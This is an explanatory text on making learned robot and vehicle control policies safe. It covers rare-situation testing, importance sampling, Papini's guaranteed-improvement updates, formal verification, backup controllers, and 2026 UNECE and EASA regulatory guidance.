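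Testing dangerous situations separately can save many trials. Suppose every failure happens when a person steps in front of the robot, and this occurs on one trip in 1,000. The overall failure rate is then below 1 in 10,000 if the robot fails on fewer than 1 in 10 of those trips, and 29 trials of that situation without a failure are enough to support this. However, the developer has to know how common the situation is and that nothing else causes failures.

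After a policy is updated, results from earlier trials may no longer apply because they tested a different policy. *Safe Policy Optimization* (Papini, 2020) analyses *importance sampling*, which reuses old data by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce. The resulting estimate of the new policy's performance is right on average but can be extremely noisy if the policies differ.

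For example, suppose a robot makes ten decisions per episode. The old policy brakes with probability 0.9 at each decision, and the new one with probability 0.5. By the standard measure of effective sample size, 30,000 episodes from the old policy are equivalent to about one episode from the new policy.

### Updates that do not make a policy worse

A robot that keeps learning after deployment changes its policy too often for anyone to test each version fully. Papini derives a way to choose each update so that expected return does not fall, except with a small probability δ.

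The method relies on a constant L that limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. If g is the exact gradient and α is the step size, the expected return rises by at least

α|g|² − α²L|g|²/2.

The first term is the gain if the slope stayed constant over the step, and the second is the most that curvature could reduce that gain. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 1/L.

L can be calculated without a model of the environment if the rewards are bounded and the policy stays sufficiently random. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed noise level σ, L is proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ cuts the safe step size to a quarter. For a softmax policy with a linear function of features, rewards and features no larger than 1, a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.99, L is about 8 million, which makes the safe step size about 0.0000001.

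When the gradient comes from sampled episodes, Papini's algorithm halves the step size and collects at least

N = 4ε²/|v|²

episodes for each update. Here v is the estimated gradient, and ε/√N is a limit on its error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. As |v| gets smaller near a stationary point, the number of episodes grows quickly.

One example is a Gaussian policy with a noise level of 1, rewards and features no larger than 1, ten-step episodes, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%. With one of the standard gradient estimators in the thesis, an update needs about 52,000 episodes if the gradient has length 1 and 5.2 million if it has length 0.1. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 updates to 5% would require a δ of 0.005% for each update, and therefore a thousand times as many episodes.

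Papini tested the method on small linear-quadratic problems. Even with one state variable, it used batches on the order of 10,000 episodes and learned very slowly. On a problem with three state variables, a faster version that assumes normally distributed gradient errors avoided the oscillations that large steps caused in an ordinary policy gradient method. But with steps a tenth as large and 100 episodes per update, the ordinary method also improved steadily, and it learned much faster than this version. Papini regards these guarantees more as a "theoretical certificate" than as a practical tool. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, starts from a similar guarantee, but the approximations that make it practical remove that guarantee.

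The guarantee ensures safety only if the reward accounts for every source of risk and the initial policy is already safe. It concerns expected return, which can rise while accidents become more common, as happens when the delivery robot switches to the short route under a crash penalty of 100. The guarantee also doesn't help a policy leave a local optimum, since a robot that rejects every small policy change that lowers its return will stay there.

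### Proving that a policy stays safe

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property in every case covered by a model. One way to verify a controller is to find a set of safe states where, from any state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set. If the system starts in the set, it stays safe indefinitely.

Suppose the line-following robot corrects 59% of its distance from the line at each step, and bumps in the floor can push it up to 0.1 metres in either direction. If it is within 0.5 metres of the line, its next distance is at most

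0.41 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.305 metres.

The robot therefore never strays more than 0.5 metres from the line. This proof covers infinitely many starting positions and sequences of bumps, which no number of trials could do. But if a bump can push the robot 0.4 metres, the calculation gives 0.605 metres and the proof fails.

With a neural network, the verifier must find limits on the network's output over a whole range of inputs. One fast method calculates a lower and upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. These limits can be much too wide because the method treats units separately. For example, if two units always have the same value as each other, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives limits of −1 and 1.

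An exact method has to keep track of how the units depend on each other. If each unit is either active or inactive, 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Practical methods can rule out many combinations at once, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

Verification also needs a precisely stated property and a model that includes everything relevant. "Stay within 0.5 metres of the line" is easy to write as an inequality, but "avoid alarming pedestrians" is not. If the robot's sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres and the model assumes perfect measurements, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot.

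### Backup controllers

A simpler component can take over when the learned policy is about to do something dangerous. Papini describes a design by Hans and colleagues (2008) that combines a function that measures how safe a state is with a backup policy that can always return the system to a safe state. As long as the backup works, the learned policy can be suboptimal or even badly wrong without causing an accident.

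Suppose a robot approaches a stationary obstacle at 2 metres per second. Its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.4 metres before braking begins and 1 metre while braking, or 1.4 metres in total. If the backup checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, it has to intervene when the obstacle is 1.6 metres away or less, because the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks.

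The calculation depends on how well the brakes work. On a wet floor that halves their effect, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop. If the backup still intervenes at 1.6 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second. A larger margin would prevent this, but it would also make the robot stop for obstacles it could have steered around.

Braking is a suitable backup only if the robot is safe once it stops. A car that stops on a railway crossing is not safe, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Papini notes that most real problems contain states from which the system cannot return, so the backup has to intervene before the system reaches them. Both the safety function and the backup policy may also be unknown. Some methods start from a small set of states known to be safe and add others as data accumulate, but they rely on assumptions to predict which unvisited states are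 safe.

The backup also affects what the policy learns. If it prevents every crash during training and its interventions don't reduce the reward, the policy isn't penalized for getting close to obstacles and may come to depend on the backup. If the backup is active only after training, it can put the policy in unfamiliar states. A developer therefore has to test the two together and record how often the backup intervenes, because the crash rate could be low even if the policy is very poor.

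### Official guidance for vehicles and aircraft

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Because a safety case concerns risk, a policy at a harmless local optimum could meet this requirement.

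GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the proposed rules, lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring after deployment. According to session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach lets manufacturers combine different kinds of evidence, but the result then depends on how well regulators can judge the argument.

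An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under a proposed amendment to the draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this driver would be a general standard for comparison, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it. No single approach is presumed to be better. A manufacturer could therefore use human driving data as a reference, but would have to justify its choice of drivers and conditions.

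The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal is meant to prepare the industry for requirements on AI that assists people or works alongside them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

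In a separate paper on its approach, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its *declared operational domain*, the conditions in which its developer intends it to operate. This evidence includes verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and *configuration control* (tracking which version of the system is in use). A developer who retrains a learned policy's network therefore cannot assume that the old test results still apply.
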